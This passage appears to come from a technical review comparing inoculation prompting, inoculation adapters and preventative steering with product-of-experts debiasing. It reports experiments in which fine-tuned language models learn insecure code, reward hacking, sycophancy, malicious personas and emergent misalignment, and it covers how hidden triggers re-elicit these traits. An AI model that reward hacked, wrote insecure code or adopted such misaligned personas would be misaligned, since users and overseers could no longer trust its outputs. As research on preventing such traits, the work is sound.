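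A prompt can also be too general. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without one. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious in general did little to protect the model. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious only when the message contained an unusual token worked well, even without naming the token. The general prompt resembles an overconfident bias-only model in debiasing, because half of the data contradict it.

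Tan and colleagues also tested inoculation prompts whose effects they had trained into the model themselves. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals under the system prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers, using one of the two sentences as the inoculation prompt. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect. It should have kept the model from learning the capitals while letting it learn Spanish in ordinary letters, but the average log-probability of such answers levelled off at about −5, or a probability of about 0.7%.

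In a second version, Alice spoke German, Bob spoke Spanish, and the later training answers were all in German. After training under "You are Alice.", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. After training under "You are a helpful assistant.", it spoke German even as Bob. The researchers then skipped the opening stage and trained the original model directly under "You are Alice." This model also spoke German as Bob, so the Alice prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only when the model already associated that prompt with German.

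The control is imperfect because skipping the first stage also removed Bob's link to Spanish and the broader lesson that names determine the language. A model first trained to speak French as Alice would be a cleaner comparison. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a prompt absorbs a trait by drawing on something the model had already learned.

### How training changes the absorber

A frozen bias-only model keeps the same strength throughout training, but a prompt's effect may weaken. In preliminary experiments with rigged code and toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation worked less well when they trained for more steps. They hypothesize that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt, and the model in effect learns to ignore it. In the d + a model, if the prompt's effect fell from 6 to 3 by the end of training, the default rate would be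 73.1% instead of 11.9%. Wichers and colleagues suggest mixing in data that exercise general instruction following to counter this.

However, longer training could weaken protection even if the prompt kept its full effect. If the prompt elicits the trait less often than it appears in the training data, the model keeps learning the trait to make up the difference, as in the toy model with a frozen prompt effect. Grant and colleagues saw a similar gradual rise in the trait when they trained a model on malicious answers under inoculation prompts.

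Measuring the trait with and without the prompt at several points in training would help separate the two explanations. The difference in log-odds should shrink if the model is learning to ignore the prompt, and stay the same if it is only learning the remainder. Wichers and colleagues tested their finished models with prompts that asked for the unwanted trait. Compared with ordinary training, inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply, made no significant difference to three, and made the Reddit model less toxic. These results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of the prompt's effect, but they don't show how the effect changed during a training run.

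### What happens when the prompt disappears

Deleting a prompt changes the model's input, and that change alone may weaken a trait through conditionalization. Riché and Warncke (2026) examined this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* by repeating and extending seven experiments from the two original inoculation papers.

Besides fixed inoculation prompts, they trained with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They checked that the irrelevant prompts did not elicit the traits before training, so any suppression from these prompts has to come from conditionalization. They also trained with sets of rephrased inoculation prompts, usually several thousand, which keep the meaning but vary the wording. If a desired trait returns under rephrasing, the fixed wording was probably suppressing it.

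The table gives their own grading of the evidence. The two source-citing rows are variants in which they added citing sources as the desired trait.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Fixed inoculation prompts reduce both traits | Rephrasing restores traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the reverse | Strong | Strong |
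| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice with source-citing | Strong | No | Part of the unwanted trait only |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Rigged Python solutions | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Toxic Reddit replies with source-citing | Moderate | No | Part of the unwanted trait only |

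The clearest results come from pairs of styles. Riché and Warncke had a model answer about 10,000 instructions in two styles at once, then fine-tuned on the answers. With French as the desired trait and playfulness as the unwanted one, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both. Using thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. But when the researchers also dropped a neutral opening line from the test prompts, making them less like the training prompts, even irrelevant prompts suppressed both traits completely. The suppression from irrelevant prompts grew with the size of the training set, which suggests that more training can strengthen a prompt's effect as well as weaken it.

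Rephrasing rarely worked as well in other setups. In the Spanish and capitals setup, it restored the desired trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one. With bad medical advice, it restored most of the narrow behaviour but left only a slight reduction in emergent misalignment. It removed all of the protection with insecure code and most of it with reward hacking.

This loss of protection is larger than we would expect if the prompts had strongly elicited the trait before training. In the toy model, suppose that fixed wording lets the prompt's effect grow as fast as the default, while varied wording holds it at 6. Rephrasing would then raise the default rate from 4.7% to 11.9%, still far below the 98.2% of ordinary training. A near-complete loss of protection suggests that the prompts had little effect at the start and gained most of it during training. This fits Riché and colleagues'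 finding that such prompts often fail to elicit misalignment. But as Riché and Warncke point out, rephrasing might also slow the learning of a useful link between the prompt and the unwanted trait, so it doesn't cleanly isolate conditionalization.

In the Spanish and capitals experiment, the fixed inoculation prompts suppressed both traits on general conversation, but irrelevant prompts suppressed neither and even made both generalize better. A fixed string of words was therefore not enough to tie the traits to the training context. Perhaps a model more readily ties other traits to a prompt that already changes its behaviour, but these experiments do not test that.

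Even a small change of system prompt lowered measured misalignment without any inoculation. This happened in the three setups that measure emergent misalignment from bad advice, insecure code or reward hacking, when models were trained under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." Varying the system prompt during training and removing it for the test does not avoid the problem either, because the markers that enclose a system prompt are still a fixed pattern.

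### When the prompt absorbs everything

An inoculation prompt can also request everything the training data teach. In the insecure code setup, a prompt describing general misalignment had no effect, but one requesting insecure code worked. Riché and Warncke warn that the second prompt may have succeeded by leaving almost nothing to learn. If a model already gives the training answers under the prompt, the training loss has little room to fall, and training no longer teaches either the desired trait or the unwanted one. They raise the same concern about the prompts that directly requested bad medical advice, reward hacking or test-specific code.

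A similar problem would arise in debiasing if developers gave the bias-only model the full input and let it learn the task. It would predict the right labels from valid features as well as biased ones, and the main model would learn little about either. Developers prevent this by restricting the bias-only model's input. In inoculation prompting, the prompt writer can restrict only what they request, and the same prompt can keep the model from learning just the unwanted trait on one dataset and everything the data teaches on another.

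### How much is absorption and how much is conditionalization

Riché and Warncke acknowledge several limitations of their experiments. Each point in their plots comes from a single training run, their models were weaker than some in the original work, and many of their traits were correlated. They could not closely reproduce two of the original settings. On the Reddit data, for instance, their starting model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original, and training lowered the score instead of raising it. They also say irrelevant prompts usually have much less effect than inoculation prompts, although the effects were equal in a few experiments.

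Other controls suggest a smaller role for conditionalization. Tan and colleagues' placebo and trigger string gave no protection. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, including sentences about food or shoe size in place of ambiance, did much worse in all four of their settings. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, a set of three prompts asking for evil behaviour lowered the trait score by about 66%, from 91.7 to 31.6, whereas neutral and random prompts lowered it by 5% at most. As a rough estimate, the change of input therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the effect.

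But Grant and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing. When they switched to a different one for testing, most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation also disappeared, and the trait weakened in several models trained under unrelated prompts. They conclude that the models had partly tied the trait to the training context, which reconciles their results with Riché and Warncke's. Prompts for sycophancy, a different trait from the one in the data, left 66% of the evil behaviour on average, but the scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt.

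The choice of trait also matters because Spanish appears in the training answers themselves, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect that appears on unrelated questions. A comment on Riché and Warncke's post suggests that conditionalization may weaken such distant effects before it weakens the behaviour in the training data. If so, an irrelevant prompt could reduce misalignment but leave insecure code intact, which would make the prompt look selective even though it absorbed nothing.

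The balance of evidence suggests that selective absorption accounts for most of inoculation's effect when the model readily shows the trait on request, the answers contain the trait, and the test context otherwise matches training. Conditionalization probably accounts for a large share when the model initially resists the training prompt and researchers measure emergent misalignment in a changed context. In between, a relevant prompt with a weak initial effect can quickly gain a stronger one during training, which has no counterpart in debiasing with a frozen bias-only model. Riché and Warncke propose that inoculation often works through this selective form of conditionalization, by helping the model tie the unwanted trait to the prompt faster than the desired trait.

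To measure the shares, they recommend using an irrelevant prompt as a baseline and changing the context equally for every model in a comparison. One way to do this is to use different system prompts for the baseline, the intervention and the test.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to reduce conditionalization rather than only measure it. It uses the inoculation prompt for only part of the training data and pairs clean examples, which lack the unwanted trait, with other prompts. In the toy model, those examples supply the missing information about the default tendency, so training no longer determines only the sum of d and a. In a further test, the researchers replaced some answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. This made the prompt a weaker trigger in every setup but had no consistent effect on the trait when they tested without a system prompt. Developers must know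 which answers are clean to use this approach, whereas product-of-experts debiasing finds the useful examples automatically, wherever the bias-only model predicts the wrong label.

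## Adapters and steering vectors as intermediate cases

A bias-only model differs from an inoculation prompt in several ways, so comparing the two cannot show which differences matter. Two other absorbers share some properties with both the model and the prompt. An inoculation adapter supplies the unwanted trait through a small set of added weights, and preventative steering supplies it by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations.

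| | Bias-only model | Inoculation adapter | Steering vector | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pattern | Training on the shortcut | Training on examples of the trait | Differences between activations with and without the trait | The model's existing response to a request |
| Fixed during training | Its output for each input | Its weights | The vector | The wording |
| Where it acts | On the label probabilities | In many layers | Usually in one layer | In the input |
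| Removal changes the input | No | No | No | Yes |

Freezing guarantees a fixed effect only for the bias-only model, whose output is combined with the main model's at the end. An adapter or steering vector acts inside the language model, and training can change how later layers respond to it. In the toy model, *a* can therefore change even when the adapter or vector is frozen.

### Inoculation adapters

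Riché and colleagues build their absorber from a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small set of trainable weights that developers attach to a model without changing its original weights. The method has three stages:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a new task adapter on data that show both traits.
3. Remove the inoculation adapter and use the model with the task adapter alone.

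In one setup, the training data gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and training on such advice causes emergent misalignment. The researchers had GPT-4.1 translate the answers into French, so that French was the desired trait and misalignment the unwanted one. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 general chat questions, with answers that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The adapter never saw the sports data. In six setups, adapters trained on the same questions as the task data suppressed the unwanted trait no better, on average, than adapters trained on different questions. Developers therefore seem to need examples of the unwanted trait, but these don't have to match their training set.

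The full comparison covers nine setups and five model families.

| Desired trait | Unwanted trait | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stating how confident it is | Poetic style | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Technical vocabulary | Misalignment from financial advice | OLMo 2 32B |
| French | Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B |
| French | Misalignment from sports advice | Qwen2.5 7B |
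| Advertising products | Misalignment from sports advice | Qwen3 32B |
| French | Writing in a cipher | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Capital letters | Hate speech | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Capital letters | Sycophancy | Gemma 2 27B base |

On average, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than prompts did, but the model also learned less of the desired trait. Prompts have the same side effect, so moving the absorber out of the prompt does not avoid the problem. The size of the adapter's advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and the results vary a lot across setups.

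The comparison favors the older methods in one respect. In the four misalignment setups, Riché and colleagues reported results for the best of three inoculation prompts and the best of three steering vectors, but they used the first adapter they trained.

A control adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as no protection. A second control, trained on an unrelated trait, reduced both traits somewhat but suppressed the unwanted one much less than the right adapter did. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have tied both traits to the adapter's presence, which would be conditionalization without changing the prompt. In most setups, the right adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, as premise 1 of the analogy requires.

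### Traits that prompts cannot bring out

The last three setups in the table test whether the model must already be able to show the trait. In the cipher setup, the first letter of each word moves forward seven places in the alphabet, the second eight, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The training answers contain only French encoded this way. Llama could not write the cipher on request. It began to learn the cipher with ordinary fine-tuning, but its decoded French scored close to 0 after 5,000 examples and only a little above 0.2 after 50,000, on a scale from 0 to 1.

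Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher. When trained with an adapter that already encoded the cipher, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher. The task adapter learned what the cipher adapter did not account for, much as the main model in product-of-experts debiasing learns what its bias-only model does not capture.

In the hate speech setup, prompts failed because the safety-trained model refused the request, but adapters suppressed the trait. The sycophancy setup used a base model, which has no instruction training and follows prompts unreliably. Only adapters helped there, and they suppressed sycophancy partially. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three setups.

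The base model also needed an extra step, because an adapter trained directly on sycophantic answers would have learned to follow instructions as well as to be sycophantic. Riché and colleagues therefore trained a temporary adapter for following instructions and kept it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter. Like restricting a bias-only model's input, this keeps useful abilities out of the component meant to absorb the unwanted behavior.

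These results suggest that inoculation requires elicitation only when it uses a prompt. An absorber with its own weights can learn a trait that the model lacks or refuses to show.

### Fewer unexpected triggers

Riché and colleagues also looked for prompts that bring out the unwanted trait without asking for it. When the training prompt was, for example, "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", they tested its negation, sentences with a similar structure, unrelated sentences that shared a word such as "dangerous", and roles such as an assistant in a sports shop. They used three setups, with 1,920 answers per model and prompt type.

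All four types of prompt could revive the trait after inoculation prompting, but none produced a new trigger after training with the plain adapter in these setups. The researchers then had an AI auditor search for harmful answers in open-ended conversations with models from the two sports setups. It found no prompts that made the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence because a search can miss triggers.

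This is probably because the model can tie what remains of the trait to the adapter, which is gone when people use the model. A user can type something that resembles an inoculation prompt but cannot easily recreate an adapter's internal effect. Direct requests for the trait still worked after either method, so the adapter makes accidental re-elicitation less likely without removing the ability. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reaches a similar conclusion about prompts.

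### Learned gates and Learned-Mixin

Riché and colleagues also tested adapters whose strength can change during training. The frozen adapter first turns a token's activation x into a short list of numbers, Ax, and then turns that list into a change to the activations. The gated version multiplies each number in the list by a factor between 0 and 1:

change = B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), where g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here A and B are the adapter's frozen weights, W and b are the gate's trainable weights, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. Training can turn the adapter down for some tokens and leave it on for others. A second variant, the complementary gate, also multiplies the task adapter's numbers by 1 − g(x), so the task adapter contributes less where the inoculation adapter contributes more.

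The simple gate retained about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. The complementary gate retained about as much of the desired trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as steering. But the simple gate left weak triggers in one setup, and the complementary gate left clear ones in two, though these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. All of these adapters are separate from the prompt and absent when the model is used, so separation alone does not prevent triggers. The triggers may appear because the gates let the absorber's strength change, or simply because the gated versions leave more of the unwanted trait in the model to be triggered.

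The nearest equivalent to a gated adapter in debiasing is Learned-Mixin, Clark and colleagues' extended product of experts. Its learned weight g(x) can shrink towards zero while the main model learns the shortcut itself, and a gate on an adapter could fail in the same way. On one version of Adversarial SQuAD, the average g(x) fell to 0.13.

Clark and colleagues counter this by penalizing the entropy of softmax(g(x) · log p_b), where p_b stands for the bias-only model's probabilities. Entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly, which happens here when g is zero, so the penalty pushes g away from zero and keeps the bias-only model in use. The penalty raised the average weight from 0.13 to 5.16.

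| Training method | HANS (BERT) | Ordinary MNLI items | Adversarial SQuAD | Ordinary SQuAD items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 84.24 | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| Plain product | 67.92 | 82.97 | 47.17 | 78.63 |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.00 | 84.29 | 42.25 | 80.39 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 66.15 | 83.97 | 51.84 | 75.94 |

On HANS, learning the weight during training restored ordinary accuracy but lost most of the gain on examples where the shortcut fails. The simple gate shows a similar trade-off between retention and suppression. The HANS differences are uncertain because scores varied by about three points between runs, and the gap between the plain product and the version with the penalty is well within that variation. The penalty made a much larger difference on SQuAD, but Clark and colleagues again chose its strength on the test set.

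Riché and colleagues instead make the gate learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter and start it half open, so the gate can adjust the inoculation adapter before the task adapter has learned much of the trait. In the toy model, this gives *a* a larger share of the change than *d*. An adapter gate can only weaken the absorber, whereas Learned-Mixin's gate can strengthen a bias-only model. With a weight of 5, for example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

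### Preventative steering

To make a steering vector for an "evil" persona, researchers collect answers from a model told to be evil and from the same model under an ordinary prompt. They average the model's activations over each set of answers and subtract the ordinary average from the "evil" one. During fine-tuning, they multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer.

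The vector is fixed, but extracting it usually requires the model to show the trait. Grant and colleagues got no evil answers from Qwen3-4B in 1,000 attempts. The vector they extracted separated refusals from normal answers, and training with it gave no protection. They had to run another model's evil answers through Qwen3-4B to get a vector that worked. A steering vector can therefore depend on elicitation much as a prompt does.

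In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers and scored the results for evil from 0 to 100. To compare prompts and steering fairly, they first trained on a version of the answers in capital letters and looked for settings that interfered equally with learning to write in capitals. The model wrote 54.8% of letters in capitals with three prompts, 50.8% with a steering strength of 2, and 99.4% with neither.

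They then measured the model's loss on the malicious answers before training and the direction in which training would push its activations. In the table, a positive push means training would move the activations towards the evil vector. The push is given as a cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two directions align.

| Added during training | Loss per token | Push along the evil direction | Evil score after training |
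|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | +0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Three evil prompts | 3.358 | +0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Evil vector, strength 2 | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The prompts made the training tokens about 40% more likely on average, which fits the account that a prompt explains away the trait. The vector made them about 23% less likely and raised the loss slightly more than a random vector of the same length did, yet it protected the model about as well as the prompts. An absorber can therefore work without making the training data more predictable overall, which we would not expect from premise 1.

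The push along the evil direction also differs. Prompts bring it close to zero, while steering reverses it, so training moves the activations away from evil. To test whether this push causes the protection, Grant and colleagues removed that component of the gradient at every layer while training for one pass through the data. With steering, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so part of the protection depended on the reversed push. With prompts, the score barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.1. Without any absorber, removing the component also made little difference, with a score of 89.6 instead of 90.0. The prompts therefore cannot work by bringing this push close to zero.

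In a further test, they turned the prompts' average effect on the activations into vectors and added them at every layer. The vectors prevented the evil trait at least as well as the three prompts had, with a score of 13.0. But the gradient they produced resembled the prompts' gradient less than the gradient from unprotected training did. So similar behavior after training is poor evidence that two absorbers work the same way.

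Neither method was better on every model. At settings chosen by the capital-letter test, prompts and steering gave similar evil scores on Qwen2.5-14B (64.1 and 62.5). On Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.9 with a single prompt and 55.8 with steering, although the steered model also learned more of the capitals.

### Why fewer prompts protect better

Grant and colleagues drew one of their three prompts at random for each training example. The evil score was 1.7 with a single fixed prompt, 31.6 with three prompts and 75.7 with ten. The sycophancy score rose similarly, from an average of 5.6 with single prompts to 79.5 with a bank of five.

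The stronger protection was also less selective. On the capitalized answers, a single evil prompt reduced the use of capitals to 2.4%. A single prompt about capitals that did not mention evil left only 18% of the evil behavior. Neutral and random prompts again had little effect.

The gradient before training does not explain the difference, because a bank's average push was similar to the push from its individual prompts. Grant and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from whether the model sees the same prompt at every step, which would fit conditionalization. A bias-only model provides no equivalent of a repeated prompt, because the main model never receives the bias-only model's output as an input.

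How cleanly a prompt separates two traits also depends partly on the training recipe. Grant and colleagues repeated the Spanish and capitals experiment from Tan and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B with translated answers. Under the Spanish prompt, the model kept 35% of its use of capitals when training covered every token, including the user's question, and 92% when it covered only the answers. With Tan and colleagues' full recipe, it kept 98%, but only 58% if the model had written the Spanish answers itself. The reverse experiment was never selective, because a prompt asking for capitals also suppressed most of the Spanish.

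### When the absorber supplies too much

An absorber can supply more of the pattern than the training data contain. Training pushes the learner the other way to compensate, and this overshoot remains after the absorber is removed. In the toy model with a frozen absorber, training ends when *d* + *a* = 4, so an *a* of 10 moves *d* from −4 to −6. Wichers and colleagues similarly assume in their theory that the data determine a target level for the trait that does not depend on the prompt.

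The same calculation applies to an overconfident bias-only model. Suppose again that 80% of the hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and that the other two labels account for 10% each. The table shows what the main model would predict from "not" alone once the combined output matches these rates.

| Bias-only model's probability of contradiction | Main model's probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
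| No bias-only model | 80% |
| 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

In the last row, contradiction ends well below the one third that ignoring "not" would give. This is a new shortcut in the opposite direction, and it would lower accuracy on ordinary test items. The entropy penalty in Learned-Mixin could encourage this, because it rewards a confident bias-only model whether or not that confidence is justified. This might partly explain why ordinary SQuAD accuracy fell furthest with the penalty, but Clark and colleagues did not test it.

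Preventative steering overshoots at the strengths where it works best. As Grant and colleagues increased the strength from zero, the loss fell until the strength reached about 0.75, then rose. Their working strength of 2 is well past that minimum. Training's push on the activations along the evil direction changed sign just before the minimum. This is expected from calculus, because training pushes the activations towards evil while adding more of the vector lowers the loss, and away from it once adding more raises the loss.

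After the model was trained at that strength and the vector was removed, its activations lay further from the evil direction than the original model's. After inoculation prompting, they lay slightly closer to it than the original's. The original model already scored 0 for evil, so an overshoot could not lower the score further. However, in a similar experiment with optimism, the score fell from 77.7 in the original model to 67.5 after steering, but was 78.5 after prompting.

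The toy model does not fit steering exactly. It predicts almost complete protection once the absorber supplies as much of the trait as the data show, but the evil score was still 63.3 at a steering strength of 1, which is already past the strength that minimizes the loss. One possible reason is that the loss covers every token in an answer, including many unrelated to evil, so the vector may start to worsen predictions of those tokens before it supplies enough of the trait. A single vector may also capture only part of what makes an answer evil.

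A frozen absorber should also remove a trait the model already has, because *d* ends at 4 − a wherever it starts. Steering behaved this way when Grant and colleagues took a model they had already trained to be evil and trained it again on the same data. With a steering strength of 2, the model's score ended 61.0 points lower than without protection, while the three prompts lowered it by only 0.7 points. At every strength they tried, steering removed about as much of the existing trait as it prevented in a fresh model. Single prompts did better on a model with a milder version of the trait, but steering still removed several times as much.

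This contrast suggests that a vector adds roughly the same amount of the trait whatever the model already does, while a prompt sets a target level and so adds little if the model is already at that level. In the toy model, the prompt's *a* would shrink as *d* rises, leaving almost nothing for training to counteract. This is an interpretation of Grant and colleagues' results, but it fits their explanation that an already evil model gives evil answers high probability, so a prompt can do little to reduce the loss.

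In this respect, steering is closer to product-of-experts debiasing than prompting is. Suppose a main model already gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 when the input contains "not", and developers add a frozen bias-only model that does the same. Their combined prediction is 0.97, but only 80% of such examples in the data are contradictions, so training pushes the main model away from the shortcut. Developers could therefore expect a bias-only model to help a classifier unlearn a shortcut, but they should not expect an inoculation prompt to do so.

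Stronger absorbers are not always better, even when they suppress the trait completely. At a strength of 3, steering reduced the use of capitals to 11.5%. At strengths of 100 and above, the evil score was close to zero only because the trained model produced gibberish. A learned gate could limit this problem. If an adapter adds 10 to the log-odds at full strength and fitting the data requires only 8, a fast-learning gate can settle at 0.8 and leave *d* at −4. Riché and colleagues' averages cannot show whether this happens, because they count any score below the original model's as equal to it.

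## Features that predict a label and traits of the answer itself

The toy model describes how strongly an absorber acts but not what it supplies. A bias-only model predicts a label from part of the input, while an inoculation prompt changes traits of the whole answer. This difference determines which training examples the model can learn from, and it may explain why inoculation prompts work on some mixed datasets and fail on others.

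### What each method absorbs

Let x be the input and c the label, which has only a few possible values. A shortcut is a function s(x) that predicts the label in the training data, so that p(c | s(x)) differs from p(c), but is related to the label differently in general use. For negation, s(x) is 1 if the hypothesis contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

Now let y be a whole generated answer. A trait is a function t(y), such as the share of the answer's words that are Spanish. It is computed from the answer alone, without the input, and depends on many tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. An answer can have several traits at once, while a classified example has one label.

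If every training answer has a trait, no feature of the input can predict which answers have it. The closest equivalent in classification is a label that is common everywhere, and under the Bayesian justification for the product of experts, the method does not correct for such a label. The formula from Clark and colleagues divides p(c | b) by p(c). If b is the same for every input, p(c | b) equals p(c) and the bias-only model contributes nothing. The method removes a general preference for common answers only when developers drop the division, as Clark and colleagues did for the picture questions. For word overlap, they excluded such a preference by giving entailment and non-entailment equal total weight when training the bias-only model.

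### Learning from counterexamples

Adding a bias-only model makes the main model learn mostly from counterexamples, the items on which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. In the earlier example, 20% of the hypotheses with "not" were not contradictions. At the start of training, these items account for 20% of the total absolute gradient on the logits without the bias-only model and 53% with it. If every hypothesis with "not" were a contradiction, the bias-only model would put nearly all its probability on the right label, and the main model would learn almost nothing from these pairs.

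For training on the product to help, the shortcut only has to leave the label partly undecided. Clark and colleagues planted a token that matched the right label just 3% of the time, so it nearly ruled out one label but didn't help choose between the other two. Training on the product raised accuracy when the token was random from 68.06% to 77.33%, close to the 78.94% of a classifier trained without the shortcut. Reweighting the examples reached only 70.36%. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights barely differed.

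The Spanish and capitals data contain no counterexamples, since every answer has both traits. But a long answer leaves a lot undecided even after the prompt has made Spanish likely. We can split the probability of the two traits as

P(Spanish and capitals) = P(Spanish) × P(capitals | Spanish)

The Spanish prompt brings the first factor close to 1 before training, so training mainly raises the second. But the developers want a high P(capitals | English), and no training answer is in English. The data fit the rules "write in capitals" and "write Spanish in capitals" equally well. Selective learning therefore depends on the model already treating letter case and language as separate choices. Playfulness and empathy are less separate, which is why inoculating against one also blocked the other.

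*Don't Inoculate Everything* tests this directly, with French as the desired trait and capitals as the unwanted one. A small share of the training answers had no capitals and came with ordinary prompts. When those answers were in French, the model used much more French after training than when they were not. Without the French answers, its use of French stayed near the level before training. Its use of capitals was low in both cases. A few answers that show one trait without the other can therefore supply information missing from the rest of the data.

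### Prompts that state a condition

An instruction to speak Spanish should raise the odds of a Spanish answer by about the same factor whatever the question. In the toy model, it adds the same *a* to the log-odds for every input. The effect of the bias-only model for "not" depends on the input. It adds about 2.1 to the log-odds of contradiction against each of the other labels when the word is present, and roughly nothing when it is absent. A prompt with a constant effect therefore resembles a shift in label frequencies more than a shortcut detector.

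Bhalla and colleagues define A separately for each input and answer, so the theory does not require a constant pull. For preference data, they count a prompt as strong if its pull is large on the examples where the unwanted concept plausibly explains a flawed label. A prompt can meet this standard by stating when the pattern applies.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompts about ambiance on restaurant reviews, each with a list of its topics and a score from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the ambiance shortcut. Inoculation prompts also worked in a second experiment, in which the shortcut was food and the reviews had no topic lists.

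These data have no counterexamples either. A bias-only model would determine whether an ambiance review's score was high or low, though not whether it was a 3 or a 4. A main model trained on the product would therefore get almost no training signal for distinguishing high scores from low ones, which the reversed test requires. The language model could presumably already distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and the prompt kept training from overriding that ability. Inoculation can thus work without counterexamples when the model already has the right alternative.

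Stating that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment worked better than an instruction to score them higher. The most exact description, which spelled out the two ranges of scores that a well-calibrated bias-only model would learn, did slightly worse.

### A mixture of Spanish and French

Tan and colleagues also tested traits that never occur together. They translated half of the answers to the school mathematics problems into Spanish and the other half into French. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 replied to general prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish." to the Spanish half only, the model reliably replied in French. When they inoculated the French half instead, it reliably replied in Spanish. In a similar experiment with German and Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B came to favor the language without the inoculation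 prompt in fewer than 50 training steps.

This dataset has counterexamples, because each French answer is an example of not using Spanish. But the researchers had to sort the answers by language to know where to put the prompt.

The result is also weak evidence that the prompt absorbs Spanish. The French half trains the model directly in the ordinary context, so the model could learn to speak French there and Spanish after any distinctive prompt. Replacing the instruction on the Spanish half with an irrelevant sentence would show how much the instruction's meaning contributes.

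### Traits that no training answer shows

In emergent misalignment, the model generalizes the unwanted trait from the training answers. Tan and colleagues used three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. After training on any of them, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to eight unrelated, open-ended questions. Training on matched data without the flaw, such as secure code or popular preferences, did not have this effect.

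The malicious-assistant prompt that worked on insecure code also worked on the other two datasets. It also reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B, although these models had become less misaligned to begin with. Without the prompt, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, though less often on problems unlike those in training. They also still exploited the scoring method in low-stakes tasks, and chose unpopular options, such as *Sharknado* over *The Godfather*, far more often than before training.

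A bias-only model has no obvious way to absorb such a trait, because it learns only what predicts the training labels, and none of these labels is about malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model perceives malicious intent behind the answers, and that the prompt accounts for this intent. This fits the mathematics of explaining away only if the prompt makes the training answers more likely. That is plausible for insecure code but less obvious for a taste in recorder solos. Measuring A on the aesthetic answers would test whether the prompt has this effect there.

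The aesthetic case may also make the trait seem further from the training data than it is. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Qwen models gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time when a prompt asked for unpopular aesthetic preferences, whether or not training had used that prompt. It attributes this to the models following a harmless instruction and the judge counting the result as misaligned. If the same happened in Tan and colleagues' tests, part of the measured misalignment would be the odd taste already present in the training answers. Odd taste can't explain all of the misalignment, because their inoculated models kept the odd taste and lost most of the misalignment.

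A training context can also prevent the generalization without requesting the trait. Jan Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment, found that insecure code did not cause it when the training requests had an educational purpose. Tan and colleagues treat this as a form of inoculation and confirm that the resulting models still write insecure code. The educational purpose gives an innocent reason for the code, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. A malicious prompt works differently, by supplying the malice. Debiasing can only work in a way analogous to the malicious prompt, because a bias-only model works by predicting the unwanted pattern.

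It is hard to predict which description will cover a trait that the answers don't show. The prompt "You are malicious." brought emergent misalignment from insecure code close to zero, but "You are evil." had much less effect. With the Hitler data in *Conditional misalignment*, a prompt about adopting an unexpected character in roleplay largely stopped the model from identifying itself as Hitler, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%.

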